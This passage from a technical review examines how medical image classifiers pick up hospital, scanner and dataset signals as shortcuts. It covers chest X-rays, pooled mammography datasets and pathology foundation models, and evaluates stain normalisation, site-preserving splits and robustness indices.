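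Jabbour and colleagues used chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection to predict whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone predicted this equally well, and their networks detected age well. A network also recognised a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, in images from their own hospital with an AUC of 0.91.

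Hill and colleagues link the diet predictions to several confounding variables. To estimate how much of the predictive signal comes from the body and how much from the centre, researchers could predict beer drinking from age, sex, weight and centre alone, then test whether adding the X-ray improves the prediction. They could also measure the AUC within each centre. If it stayed near 0.73, the centre could not be the main cue.

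This distinction affects how developers should respond, because removing all traces of the equipment would not stop a model from using body weight, and a model of knee arthritis ought to use some of the same anatomy. In either case, the result does not mean that knees reveal diet. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a later commentary on the misuse of language about AI, cites the experiment as a reminder that associations found by a network are not causes.

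### Diagnosis with the lungs hidden

Developers often crop a chest X-ray to the lungs to make a model use the relevant part of the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) examined how much a model can learn from the rest of the image. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest and trained networks to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion).

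The researchers trained separate networks on five versions of the images. One was the full image. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their exact outline or with a rectangle that also covered much of the area between them. The last two kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. The researchers normalised all the images and, during training, rotated them by up to 45 degrees, flipped them and changed their brightness.

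With the whole rectangle hidden in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, which had the lowest AUC of the five conditions. Some of this performance came from patient demographics and how staff took the X-ray. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks scored higher than this model for every condition, so they must have used additional information near the edges of the image.

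A radiology resident with five years' experience identified only two of the 35 cases of the conditions in chest X-rays with the lungs hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs were hidden.

Areas outside the lungs can also show real signs of disease. Fluid collects around the lung, so part of an effusion may lie outside the exact outline, though the rectangle should cover most of it. Other cues reflect treatment, such as the pacemaker that the networks sometimes relied on when predicting an enlarged heart. PadChest comes from a single hospital, so recognising the hospital could not have helped the networks, but they may have recognised a department or a machine, as the network trained on Mount Sinai's X-rays did.

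More surprisingly, networks trained on full pictures did better for all five conditions on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, where some scores were no better than chance. This is imperfect evidence that they ignored the lungs, because images with only lungs are mostly black and the networks had never seen anything like them. The networks' features for full pictures were also less similar to their features for images with only lungs than to those for images without lungs. The networks trained on images with the lungs hidden are better evidence, because they saw the same kind of image in training and testing.

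Cropping an X-ray around the lungs removes the edges of the picture, where much of this extra information lies, so it protects against markers, text and shoulders. It doesn't protect against differences in texture, because it keeps everything inside the crop. Dack and Dai could identify which collection an X-ray came from almost perfectly using the lungs, heart and aorta.

Sourget and colleagues also tested their networks on NIH images. Networks trained on the rectangle around the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.67, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full pictures. This doesn't show whether cropping helps at a new hospital, because all the NIH test images were full pictures, so both the hospital and the kind of image were new to the networks trained on crops. A fair comparison would test those networks on cropped NIH images.

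The same researchers found a case where cropping seemed to work. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, networks trained and tested with the disc hidden performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full photographs.

However, the crop may have introduced another shortcut. The visible area followed the outline of the disc and so revealed its size. Size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, which doctors judge by comparing the disc with the hollow at its centre. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to size, even though its input was the part of the eye that a doctor would examine.

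## Mammograms pooled from three datasets

Few women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a screening programme supplies few cancer images for training a model. Developers can add cancer images from public datasets and put all the images through the same preprocessing. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested whether the added images help, and whether a classifier can still identify which dataset an image came from after preprocessing.

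### Three sources and one pipeline

The researchers wanted a model for a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's dataset of 5,997 exams, all from one type of GE digital machine. An exam normally has four images, two of each breast. Cancer was present in 149 exams (2.5%). In another 1,516, a radiologist saw something suspicious but further tests ruled out cancer.

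The borrowed images came from two public datasets. CBIS-DDSM contains American film mammograms from four institutions, digitized on several scanners, according to Lee, Gimenez and colleagues (2017), in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis*. CMMD contains digital mammograms taken on GE and Siemens machines at two Chinese hospitals. Its images have 8 bits per pixel (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types*), compared with 16 for the Newfoundland images. Every patient in the two public datasets had a benign or malignant lesion, so neither dataset includes normal exams.

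All the images went through the same preprocessing. The software applied the lookup tables in each file, which convert a manufacturer's pixel values into the brightness a radiologist would see, and inverted any image with black and white reversed. It scaled the pixel values by each image's own minimum and maximum, blacked out everything except the breast, cropped to the breast with a 10% margin and mirrored right breasts so that every breast faced the same way. During training, it also rotated images by up to 10 degrees, resized them by up to 10%, shifted them by up to 5% and slightly changed their brightness and contrast.

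These steps remove text labels and differences in orientation, but not film grain, blur or differences in contrast between tissues. They may not hide an image's bit depth either. An 8-bit image has at most 256 brightness levels, and min-max scaling spreads these levels out without adding new ones. Resizing would fill many of the gaps, though, by blending neighbouring pixels.

The light augmentation was also unlikely to hide the differences between machines. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner, using random colour changes and blur among their augmentations. Raising the contrast of test images by 70% or their brightness by 50% had little effect on the networks, but real images from other scanners reduced their AUC substantially. The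 test sets had the same mix of breast densities, so differences in density could not explain the drop.

### Identifying the dataset

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues extracted image features with a frozen copy of Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model pretrained on mammograms. They then trained a linear probe on those features to identify the dataset each image came from. Its accuracies for the three datasets were 99.7%, 98.8% and 100%, and the average AUC was 0.9998. Unequal dataset sizes cannot explain this result, because accuracy was high for each dataset separately.

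Part of the task was easy, because film and digital mammograms differ greatly. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* (Velarde, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested published cancer detectors on both kinds. Three models from New York University had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.90 on CMMD but only 0.50 to 0.56 on CBIS-DDSM. A model from another group, developed using CBIS-DDSM, had an AUC of 0.53 on CMMD and 0.70 on CBIS-DDSM.

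But the classifier also separated the Newfoundland images from CMMD almost perfectly, although both datasets are digital and include images from GE machines. Image size does not obviously explain this either. The smaller of the two Newfoundland formats is 1915 by 2295 pixels, only one pixel larger in each dimension than CMMD's, and the software cropped every image.

Differences between the patients probably helped the classifier. The women in the Newfoundland data were about 60 years old on average, and those in CMMD were about 48. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, which look whiter on a mammogram. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found substantial differences in breast density between CBIS-DDSM, a version of CMMD and a Vietnamese dataset.

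The datasets also differed in diagnosis, since almost all the Newfoundland images were free of cancer and all the outside patients had lesions. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the result, because a linear classifier on the same features detected cancer in Newfoundland images with an AUC of only 0.737, and lesions would not help distinguish CBIS-DDSM from CMMD.

A cleaner test would compare only images with the same diagnosis. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ran an equivalent test on blood-cell images. It used linear classifiers on the features of 11 frozen models to identify which of four scanners had made an image. Their average score was still 0.990 when all the images showed the same type of white blood cell. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues could run this test on cancer images alone.

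Other evidence suggests that Mammo-CLIP's features carry information about which dataset an image came from. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, 2025) plotted Mammo-CLIP's features for mammograms from several countries in two dimensions. Images from the same dataset formed tight groups. Features from two models pretrained on other X-rays formed no such groups, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier would find.

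### Adding outside cases

For the screening test, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features to separate normal from abnormal images. They first used only Newfoundland images, then repeated the training with abnormal cases added from CMMD, CBIS-DDSM or both. All the normal images came from Newfoundland. They tested every version on the same held-out Newfoundland images and on mixed test sets that included abnormal images from the added datasets.

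| Abnormal cases in training | AUC, Newfoundland test (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686–0.785) | 0.66 | 0.66 | not tested |
| Newfoundland and CMMD | 0.644 (0.582–0.703) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.653 |
| Newfoundland and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 (0.576–0.695) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.651 |
| All three | 0.620 (0.550–0.684) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.648 |

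Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal images it leaves unflagged. Both columns refer to the Newfoundland test and use the same cut-off score, which the researchers chose for the first model.

Adding the outside cases made the model worse at its intended task. All three falls in AUC were statistically significant, but the test set had only about 30 cancer exams (a fifth of 149), or 130 images. The fall in sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.55 therefore means that the model missed roughly 14 more images. The significance test also treated the four images from an exam as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes the p-values too low. They emphasise that the AUC fell further with two outside datasets than with one, but the difference between 0.640 and 0.620 is well within the uncertainty.

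### Did the model learn the source instead of the disease?

Every outside image in training was abnormal, so the model could label these images correctly just by recognising that they came from outside. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that this drew the model towards detecting an image's source instead of the disease.

The mixed test sets are a good check on this explanation, because every outside image in them was abnormal too. A model that treated outside images as abnormal would rank all of them above the normal Newfoundland images, for an AUC of 1 on those cases. The AUC for the whole mixed set is a weighted average:

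mixed AUC = (1 − w) × (AUC for Newfoundland cases) + w × (AUC for outside cases)

where w is the share of abnormal images that come from outside. If half of them came from CMMD and the model scored Newfoundland cases as well as before, the mixed AUC would be 0.5 × 0.644 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.822. The actual figure was 0.653.

The paper does not give w, the share of outside images among the abnormal test images. For a perfect source shortcut to produce the three mixed results, w would have to be only about 2.5%, 3% and 7%. That seems unlikely, because CMMD alone has 3,712 images and the Newfoundland data have only 652 images from cancer exams. If half the abnormal test images came from outside, an AUC of 0.653 would mean the model scored about 0.66 on the outside cases, hardly better than on the Newfoundland ones.

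This is puzzling, because the origin test showed that a linear classifier could easily identify an image's source from these features. Training may have stopped before the screening model learned to use the source. The researchers kept the version with the best AUC on a validation set, and if that set contained only Newfoundland images, recognising the source would not have improved the model's score. The mixed results are still hard to reconcile with a model that had learned to treat outside images as abnormal.

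The specificity figures are also evidence against the explanation. A model that had learned to associate Newfoundland with health should give lower scores to all Newfoundland images. At a fixed cut-off, it would miss more cancers, which lowers sensitivity, but raise fewer false alarms, which raises specificity. Sensitivity did fall, but specificity stayed the same or fell slightly. Lowering every Newfoundland score by the same amount would also leave the ranking of those images, and therefore their AUC, unchanged.

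Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for a similar pattern in chest X-rays. If a model uses the hospital as a shortcut, its accuracy should rise for patients whose diagnosis the hospital predicts correctly and fall for the others. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital lowered the accuracy of the worst-performing group. In 37 of those 47, the accuracies changed as expected if the model were using the shortcut. In the mammography experiment, accuracy fell for the Newfoundland cancers but did not rise for the normal Newfoundland images.

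The origin test therefore shows that site signal survives this pipeline, but the screening results do not show that the signal caused the fall in AUC.

### Other explanations for the fall

Many lesions in the cases added from outside datasets are clearly visible, while screening cancers are often subtle. A model trained mostly on obvious lesions may learn little about subtle ones.

The labels may also conflict. The paper describes the added images both as cancers and as biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases, and the outside datasets contain many benign lesions. Of the CBIS-DDSM images that Germani and colleagues used, 1,253 showed benign lesions and 1,220 showed malignant ones. In Newfoundland, a suspicious finding that proved harmless counted as a false alarm instead of a positive case. If the added images included benign lesions, the model may have learned to flag findings that count as healthy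 under the Newfoundland labels.

The training procedure could also have caused harm. Each batch of 80 images contained exactly 20 abnormal ones, however many outside cases the researchers added. If outside cases outnumbered Newfoundland cancers by four to one and the software was equally likely to draw any of them, only 4 of the 20 would come from Newfoundland, so each batch would contain far fewer of the cancers the model had to detect.

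Age is another possibility. In Newfoundland, women with cancer were slightly older on average than women with normal exams (61.9 against 60.2 years), but the CMMD patients were much younger than both. Adding their images could teach the model to treat the dense breasts of younger women as a sign of cancer, which would affect its ranking of Newfoundland images. However, such a model should also have scored CMMD's cases highly in the mixed test.

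### Adding normal images as well

The most informative control would add both normal and abnormal images from the outside sources, in the same proportions as in the Newfoundland training data, so that the source no longer predicted the label. If the AUC recovered, the link between source and label would be the likely cause of the fall. If it stayed low, differences in the images, lesions or labels would be the more likely cause.

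Hwang, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control in *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks*. They trained three networks on digital mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, then trained them again with normal and abnormal film images added. On digital images, the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.776 for one network, from 0.870 to 0.860 for another and from 0.904 to 0.873 for the third. Adding film images can therefore reduce performance on digital images even when the film images include both classes.

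In that experiment, the normal film images came from DDSM, the older collection behind CBIS-DDSM, in an obsolete file format, while the abnormal ones came from CBIS-DDSM in a modern format. The two sets went through different conversions, which may have left a cue to the label. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) warns that the sharpness left by an export step can reveal a label. Hwang and colleagues also describe calculating their results by resampling all 2,414 digital images, which would include the training images, so the AUCs may be too high.

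Pooling does not always reduce performance. Germani and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen Mammo-CLIP features, but most of their datasets included more than one diagnosis. Classifiers trained on a single dataset had an average F1 score of 0.73 on their own datasets but 0.37 across all the test sets, compared with 0.65 across all the test sets for one trained on the pooled data. The pooled classifier may still have used an image's source as a cue, because its training and test images came from the same datasets and the mix of diagnoses differed between those datasets.

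Even a well-balanced control might not restore the original AUC. When Compton and colleagues equalised disease rates between hospitals, the result improved in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had made it worse. But training on the balanced pair beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45.

DDSM's normal film images would make this control possible for CBIS-DDSM, as long as researchers converted the normal and abnormal images in the same way. CMMD has no normal images to add. DDSM also includes a radiologist's rating, from 1 to 5, of how subtle each lesion is, so researchers could add only subtle cancers and test whether severity explains the fall. For a quicker check that needs no retraining, they could run the existing model, trained with CBIS-DDSM cases, on normal film images and see whether it flags them as abnormal more often than it flags normal images from Newfoundland.

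## Tissue slides, stain normalisation and pathology foundation models

Slides from different pathology laboratories often differ visibly in colour, and stain normalisation is designed to reduce that difference. It therefore has a better chance of removing site signal than the general-purpose preprocessing steps used on X-rays and mammograms.

### From tissue to image

To examine a suspected tumour, a laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. A technician cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. A scanner photographs the section through a microscope. The image is too large for most networks to process whole, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles.

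In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) describe how each stage of preparing and digitising a slide leaves traces in the image. Freezing tissue produces different artefacts from fixing it in formalin. The colour depends on the stain's recipe and how long the laboratory applies it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and saving the image can add compression artefacts.

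### How stain normalisation works

Stain absorbs light, and the first step is to convert each pixel's brightness into a measure of absorption called optical density:

D = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is the brightness through the tissue and I₀ is the brightness through bare glass. Tissue that lets through 10% of the light has a density of 1, and tissue that lets through 1% has a density of 2. Doubling the amount of stain doubles the density, and where two stains overlap, their densities add up:

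D = c_H h + c_E e

The amounts of haematoxylin and eosin in the pixel are c_H and c_E. The stain vectors h and e give how strongly one unit of each stain absorbs red, green and blue light. Typical values are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin lets through about 21% of red light, 6% of green and 45% of blue, so it looks purple.

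Macenko normalisation, one of the two most common methods, estimates the stain vectors from the image. It discards nearly transparent pixels and plots the rest as points in three dimensions, with one dimension for each colour channel. Every pixel is a mixture of two stains, so the points lie close to a flat plane, in a wedge between the two stain vectors. The method fits this plane and takes the edges of the wedge as the vectors. It then calculates how much of each stain every pixel contains, rescales those amounts so that their high values match those of a reference image, and rebuilds the picture with the reference's stain vectors.

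Suppose one laboratory leaves its slides in haematoxylin for longer, so that every pixel has 1.5 times as much of the stain. The high values are then also 1.5 times as large, so rescaling cancels the difference.

Reinhard normalisation is simpler. It converts the image to a colour space that separates lightness from hue, then shifts and rescales each channel to match the reference's mean and standard deviation. It can go wrong in the same way as histogram matching. A tile full of tumour cells is more purple than average because it has many nuclei, so matching its average colour to that of an ordinary tile makes it too pink.

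Both methods change each pixel's colour without considering its neighbours, so neither can reverse differences in blur, noise or compression.

Colour augmentation randomly varies the slides' colours during training. Howard and colleagues used a light version, which multiplied hue, saturation and brightness by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and a heavy version, which multiplied hue and saturation by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. In the earlier example of two hospitals whose gain differed by 20%, the narrower range did almost nothing to hide that difference.

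### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a US collection of more than 20,000 slide images covering 24 types of tumour. *Biased data, biased AI* examined a part of it to which more than 140 institutions contributed. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs identified the contributing institution with 70% accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with more than 86% accuracy.

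Howard and colleagues tested whether normalisation and augmentation prevent networks from identifying the source of TCGA slides. They trained networks on slides from six cancers and measured how well the networks distinguished each site from all the others. Without normalisation, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the cancers. It stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every normalisation method tested, including conversion to greyscale, and colour augmentation didn't prevent site detection either. A network given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours had an average AUC of 0.623, so differences between patients explain only a small part of the result.

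Texture probably explains why normalisation did so little. The researchers compared simple colour statistics, such as average redness, with texture measures based on how often two brightness values occur side by side. Normalisation made some colour statistics more alike across breast cancer sites, but every texture measure still differed more between sites than any colour statistic did.

Colour differences can also remain after normalisation. In a second experiment, Howard and colleagues took slides from a single hospital and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of some of them by up to 5%. When all the target slides had this change, a network identified them with an AUC of 1.00. The most effective normalisation method, a greyscale one, reduced this only to 0.934.

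### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Many TCGA studies tested their models on patients from the same hospitals that had supplied the training images. To measure how much this inflated the results, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, such as tumour grade, gene mutations and survival. They used threefold cross-validation, splitting the patients into three groups and testing on each group a network trained on the other two.

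Patients from one hospital could be in all three groups in the standard version. The site-preserving version kept each hospital's patients together in one group, so the network was never trained on data from a test hospital.

A random assignment of hospitals could put most of the patients with a mutation in one group. The researchers therefore used an optimisation program to find the assignment that minimises

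Σ (n − N / k)²

where n is the number of patients in a group with a particular label, N is the total number with that label, and k is the number of groups. The sum runs over all groups and labels. Suppose four hospitals have 30, 20, 10 and 40 patients with a mutation, and there are two groups. Putting the first two hospitals together gives 50 and 50, an error of zero. Putting the first and last together gives 70 and 30, an error of 20² + 20² = 800. The program balanced the groups as well as the standard split did for 32 of the 58 characteristics.

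The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with the site-preserving split. With the standard split, networks appeared to predict 56 of the characteristics better than chance, but 20 of those were no longer detectable when the networks were tested on hospitals absent from their training data. The AUC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The AUC for a rearrangement of the *ALK* gene in one type of lung cancer fell from 0.678 to 0.404, although some of the mutations studied are rare enough that chance could have affected the results.

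On images from a new hospital, predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, hardly changed, while ancestry, which varies greatly between hospitals, became undetectable. If the new images had simply been harder to read, every prediction should have suffered. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the standard split wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of other ancestries significantly more often than networks trained with the site-preserving split. Only three patients in that test had European ancestry, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

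Normalisation and augmentation helped somewhat. With them, 17.5% to 26.8% of the predictable characteristics became undetectable at new hospitals, compared with 35.7% without them. Macenko normalisation gave the lowest figure. Howard and colleagues recommend continuing to use these methods, but also keeping all of a hospital's slides on the same side of the split whenever the outcome varies between hospitals.

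### Stain normalisation with foundation models

Pathology developers now usually train a small classifier on the features that a frozen foundation model produces for each tile. These models were pretrained on slides from thousands of patients, often with colour augmentation, so their features might not depend on which laboratory prepared the slide.

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested did not eliminate these effects. They trained linear probes on the models' features to identify the site each tile came from, using lung cancer slides from five sites and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. For most models, the probes identified the site of more than 90% of the lung tiles and almost all the lymph node tiles. After Macenko or Reinhard normalisation, accuracy was still above 80% for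 lung tiles and 97% for lymph node tiles.

Simpler classifiers that compare distances between tiles lost more accuracy than the probes did. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalisation removes the most prominent part of the site signal and leaves subtler parts that a trained classifier can still find.

They then tested whether a cancer detector would use the signal by training linear classifiers to recognise tumour tissue in the lymph node tiles, varying how strongly the hospital predicted the label. In the most extreme version, all the tumour tiles came from one hospital and all the normal tiles from the other. The test tiles had the opposite arrangement. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training, but in the most extreme version it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. It had already dropped considerably when five sixths of one hospital's training tiles and one sixth of the other's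 showed tumour.

Stain normalisation raised accuracy on the unbalanced versions, but accuracy stayed below 50% in the extreme case, where site and label matched perfectly. As with the brain scans of men and women from different studies, training on such data does not favour the real sign over the site signal. On the intermediate versions, which are closer to real data, two of the newer models, UNI and Virchow, did better than older ones. A probe could identify the hospital more easily from their features, but this stronger site signal did not lead the models to rely on it more.

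In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) measured how strongly tiles from the same slide group together in a model's features. Stain normalisation weakened this grouping by only 5.5% to 20.5% across six models. But some grouping is natural, because tiles from one slide usually show the same tumour.

Normalisation can also help or harm diagnosis, regardless of its effect on site signal. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), foundation models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on a stain-normalised collection of colorectal tissue tiles and 86.9% on the version without normalisation. But in *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, Macenko normalisation made classifiers worse at identifying molecular subtypes in 289 patients from a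 new hospital. The average AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.688 with features from the UNI model and from 0.753 to 0.701 with features from the CTransPath model. Developers therefore need to test normalisation on their own task.

### The Robustness Index

A probe shows that features contain the hospital, but not whether the hospital matters more or less than the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index to compare the two. For each tile, they find the k tiles with the most similar features, using k = 50. The index is

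R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all the tiles.

As an example, the index can be calculated for two tiles with k = 10. The first tile has five neighbours that share both its cancer type and its centre, one that shares only the cancer type, three that share only the centre and one that shares neither. It therefore adds 6 to the numerator, which counts neighbours with the same cancer type, and 8 to the denominator, which counts neighbours from the same centre. The second tile has four neighbours that share both, five that share only the cancer type and one that shares only the centre, so it adds 9 to the numerator and 5 to the denominator. The index is 15/13, or about 1.15, which means that cancer type influences the features slightly more than the centre does.

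De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 TCGA tiles covering five cancer types and five centres. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine scored below 1, including Virchow and UNI2-h (both 0.93), UNI (0.88), Phikon (0.84) and Phikon-v2 (0.74). Phikon-v2 scored lower than its predecessor, Phikon, so newer versions were not always better.

A classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified a tile's centre with 99.3% accuracy and its cancer type with 83%. A simple method copied the label of similar tiles to each test tile. When it got the cancer type wrong, the misleading tiles came from the same centre as the test tile in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

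A score of about 1, the midpoint of the index, is ambiguous. The five centres in this test set have the same group sizes as the five cancer types, so a model whose features were pure noise would also get that score. Developers therefore need to check how accurately the model predicts disease as well.

### PathoROB

PathoROB is a larger benchmark built on the same idea. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped to develop it, it covers about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its developers tested 20 foundation models and published the results in June 2026. Every model had weaknesses, and probes identified a tile's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled an obviously malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

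PathoROB uses a different formula for the index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. Neighbours that share both no longer count, so they don't move the score towards the middle. The two tiles in the example have an SO of 1 + 5 = 6 and an OS of 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two influences are equal. Virchow2's score of 0.86 on this scale therefore doesn't contradict its earlier score of 1.2.

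BIFOLD reports that methods applied after pretraining substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate it. It gives no separate result for stain normalisation, for which the best direct evidence remains the 2024 experiment by Kömen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PathoROB.

An average index can hide many vulnerable tiles. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that only 10% to 46% of PathoROB's lymph node tiles contributed to the index, depending on the model. For the rest, each neighbour shared either both class and centre with the tile or neither. The researchers therefore searched beyond these neighbours and, for every tile, compared the distance to the nearest tiles of the same class from other centres with the distance to the nearest tiles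 of the other class from the same centre.

By this measure, all 20 pathology models had tiles for which the centre mattered at least as much as the disease. The share of such tiles ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. The centre was easy to identify even for models with a good index. Virchow2 had one of the highest scores, and a simple classifier identified the centre from its features with 96% balanced accuracy. Features from a model trained on everyday photographs gave 91%, so pathology training is not the only source of the signal. Untrained networks had similarly preserved the site of brain scans.

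It is less certain whether a better index leads to better diagnosis. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals. Models whose features separated the hospitals less tended to classify tumours more accurately. But there were only eight models, and they also differed in size and training data. Changing the site signal within a single model is a better test.

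### Training on the same tissue, stained and scanned in several ways

Random colour changes are based on a developer's guess about how laboratories differ. A more direct approach is to scan the same tissue on several machines, or stain neighbouring sections with several recipes, and train a model to treat the resulting images alike. These image pairs contain the real changes in colour, sharpness, noise and compression together.

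*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies this approach to the foundation models themselves, with a method called SPECTRA. It trains on images from PLISM, a public dataset of slides containing 46 types of human tissue. A laboratory stained neighbouring sections with 13 protocols and scanned each on seven machines, giving 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Software aligned the images so that each of 16,278 locations appears in every combination.

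At each training step, the software picks two combinations and 900 locations. The model receives a tile from the first combination and has to find the same location among the 900 tiles from the second. If s is the similarity between two tiles' features, the core of the loss is

−log [ exp(s_match / 0.07) / Σ exp(s / 0.07) ]

where the sum covers all 900 candidates. With only two candidates, similarities of 0.9 for the right tile and 0.8 for the wrong one would give the right tile a probability of 81%. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help the model choose between them. Features that reflect the tissue do help.

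The researchers froze the original weights and trained small added layers, equal to less than 5% of the model's size. They left two scanners and three stains out of training, then tested the tuned models on images from scanner and stain combinations that included at least one of these. The models had to find the right tile among 256. When only the scanner changed, they did so at least 99% of the time, up from between 75% and 98% before tuning. When only the stain changed, accuracy rose from between 56% and 83% to between 88% and 93%.

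The next table gives the PathoROB index and the average AUC on 38 slide classification tasks from CPTAC, a separate cancer collection.

| Foundation model | Index before | Index after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
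| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

All seven models improved on both measures. The gains in the index are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They did not use the AUCs for that decision, so the AUCs are better evidence that tuning preserved useful information.

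After tuning, performance on a TCGA tissue classification task fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. Four of the seven models also became less well calibrated on a wider set of tasks. The TCGA result could mean that tuning removed biological information, or that the original models had been using signs of the hospital to classify tissue, since hospitals contributed different cancers to TCGA. Repeating the task with a site-preserving split would help distinguish these explanations.

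*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains for ten models. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. Before tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node tiles clustered partly by which of five medical centres the tiles came from, with no relation to whether a tile contained cancer. After tuning, they clustered largely by cancer status and no longer by centre, although none of the five centres had supplied tuning images. The paper does not disclose the tuning method or training data, so its results can't show that matched tissue was responsible.

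### A classifier that ignores the scanner

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, left eight foundation models unchanged and applied the same idea to the small network that makes the prediction. They trained it on slides that included the same tissue sections scanned on different machines, and added two penalties to the usual loss. The first penalty made the network's features for the same piece of tissue more alike across scanners, while keeping the features of different patients distinct. The second was the squared difference between the final scores for two scans of the same section, so scores of 0.7 and 0.5 would add a penalty of 0.04.

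Networks that predict survival in colorectal cancer were tested on 2,875 patients from a separate trial. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in the UK and another stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. Networks with ordinary training put different slides from the same patient in the same risk group 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the foundation model. When networks were trained with the penalties, agreement exceeded 95% for six of the eight foundation models, and survival predictions were about as accurate as with ordinary training, or better.

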